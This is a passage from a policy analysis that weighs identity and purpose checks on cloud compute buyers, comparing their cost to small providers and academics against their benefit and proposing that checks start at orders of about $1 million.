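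Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion to comply with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect compute checks to cost much less because they would involve only a few large sellers and a few very large customers. That argument fails if the checks extend to small customers. One price index covers 75 cloud providers, and marketplaces add hosts who own a few cards each. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, filed nearly 40 pages of comments on the 2024 proposal (i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024)).

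Researchers would mostly lose time. Under MIRI's draft, a university group with a $21,000 training run would have to notify an inspector and might have to wait for an answer. Many academics already have no budget for cloud computing, so extra paperwork could push them further towards fine-tuning other people's models.

The benefit would be small if the only aim were to stop dangerous training, because no budget in this reference comes close to covering the training of a model like the strongest of 2026. Small groups can do more harm by running or fine-tuning models that someone else has trained, and a seller can't detect that from the size of the bill. The seller would have to look at what the customer was doing to tell an attack on a browser from ordinary security research.

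Heim and colleagues argue that records would help investigators trace an incident after something has gone wrong, because they would connect computing use with real people. This is the best reason to verify small renters' identities, and a basic check would be enough, without a statement of purpose or any monitoring of the work.

Checks on large orders are much easier to justify. Someone who wants 4,096 linked GPUs for a month already has to negotiate with a seller, probably months ahead. Asking who they are and what they plan to train would add little to the cost, and few such customers are private individuals with much privacy to lose. A duty to ask, starting at about $1 million, would cover the two largest budgets and exempt nearly all hobbyists and most academics.

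Checks outside the sale of compute may do more to prevent misuse by small buyers. Anthropic's framework recommends that DNA synthesis companies screen orders and verify customers who request dangerous sequences. It also calls for fixing software flaws faster. These measures work the same way whether an attacker rents a GPU, owns one or uses a hosted model.
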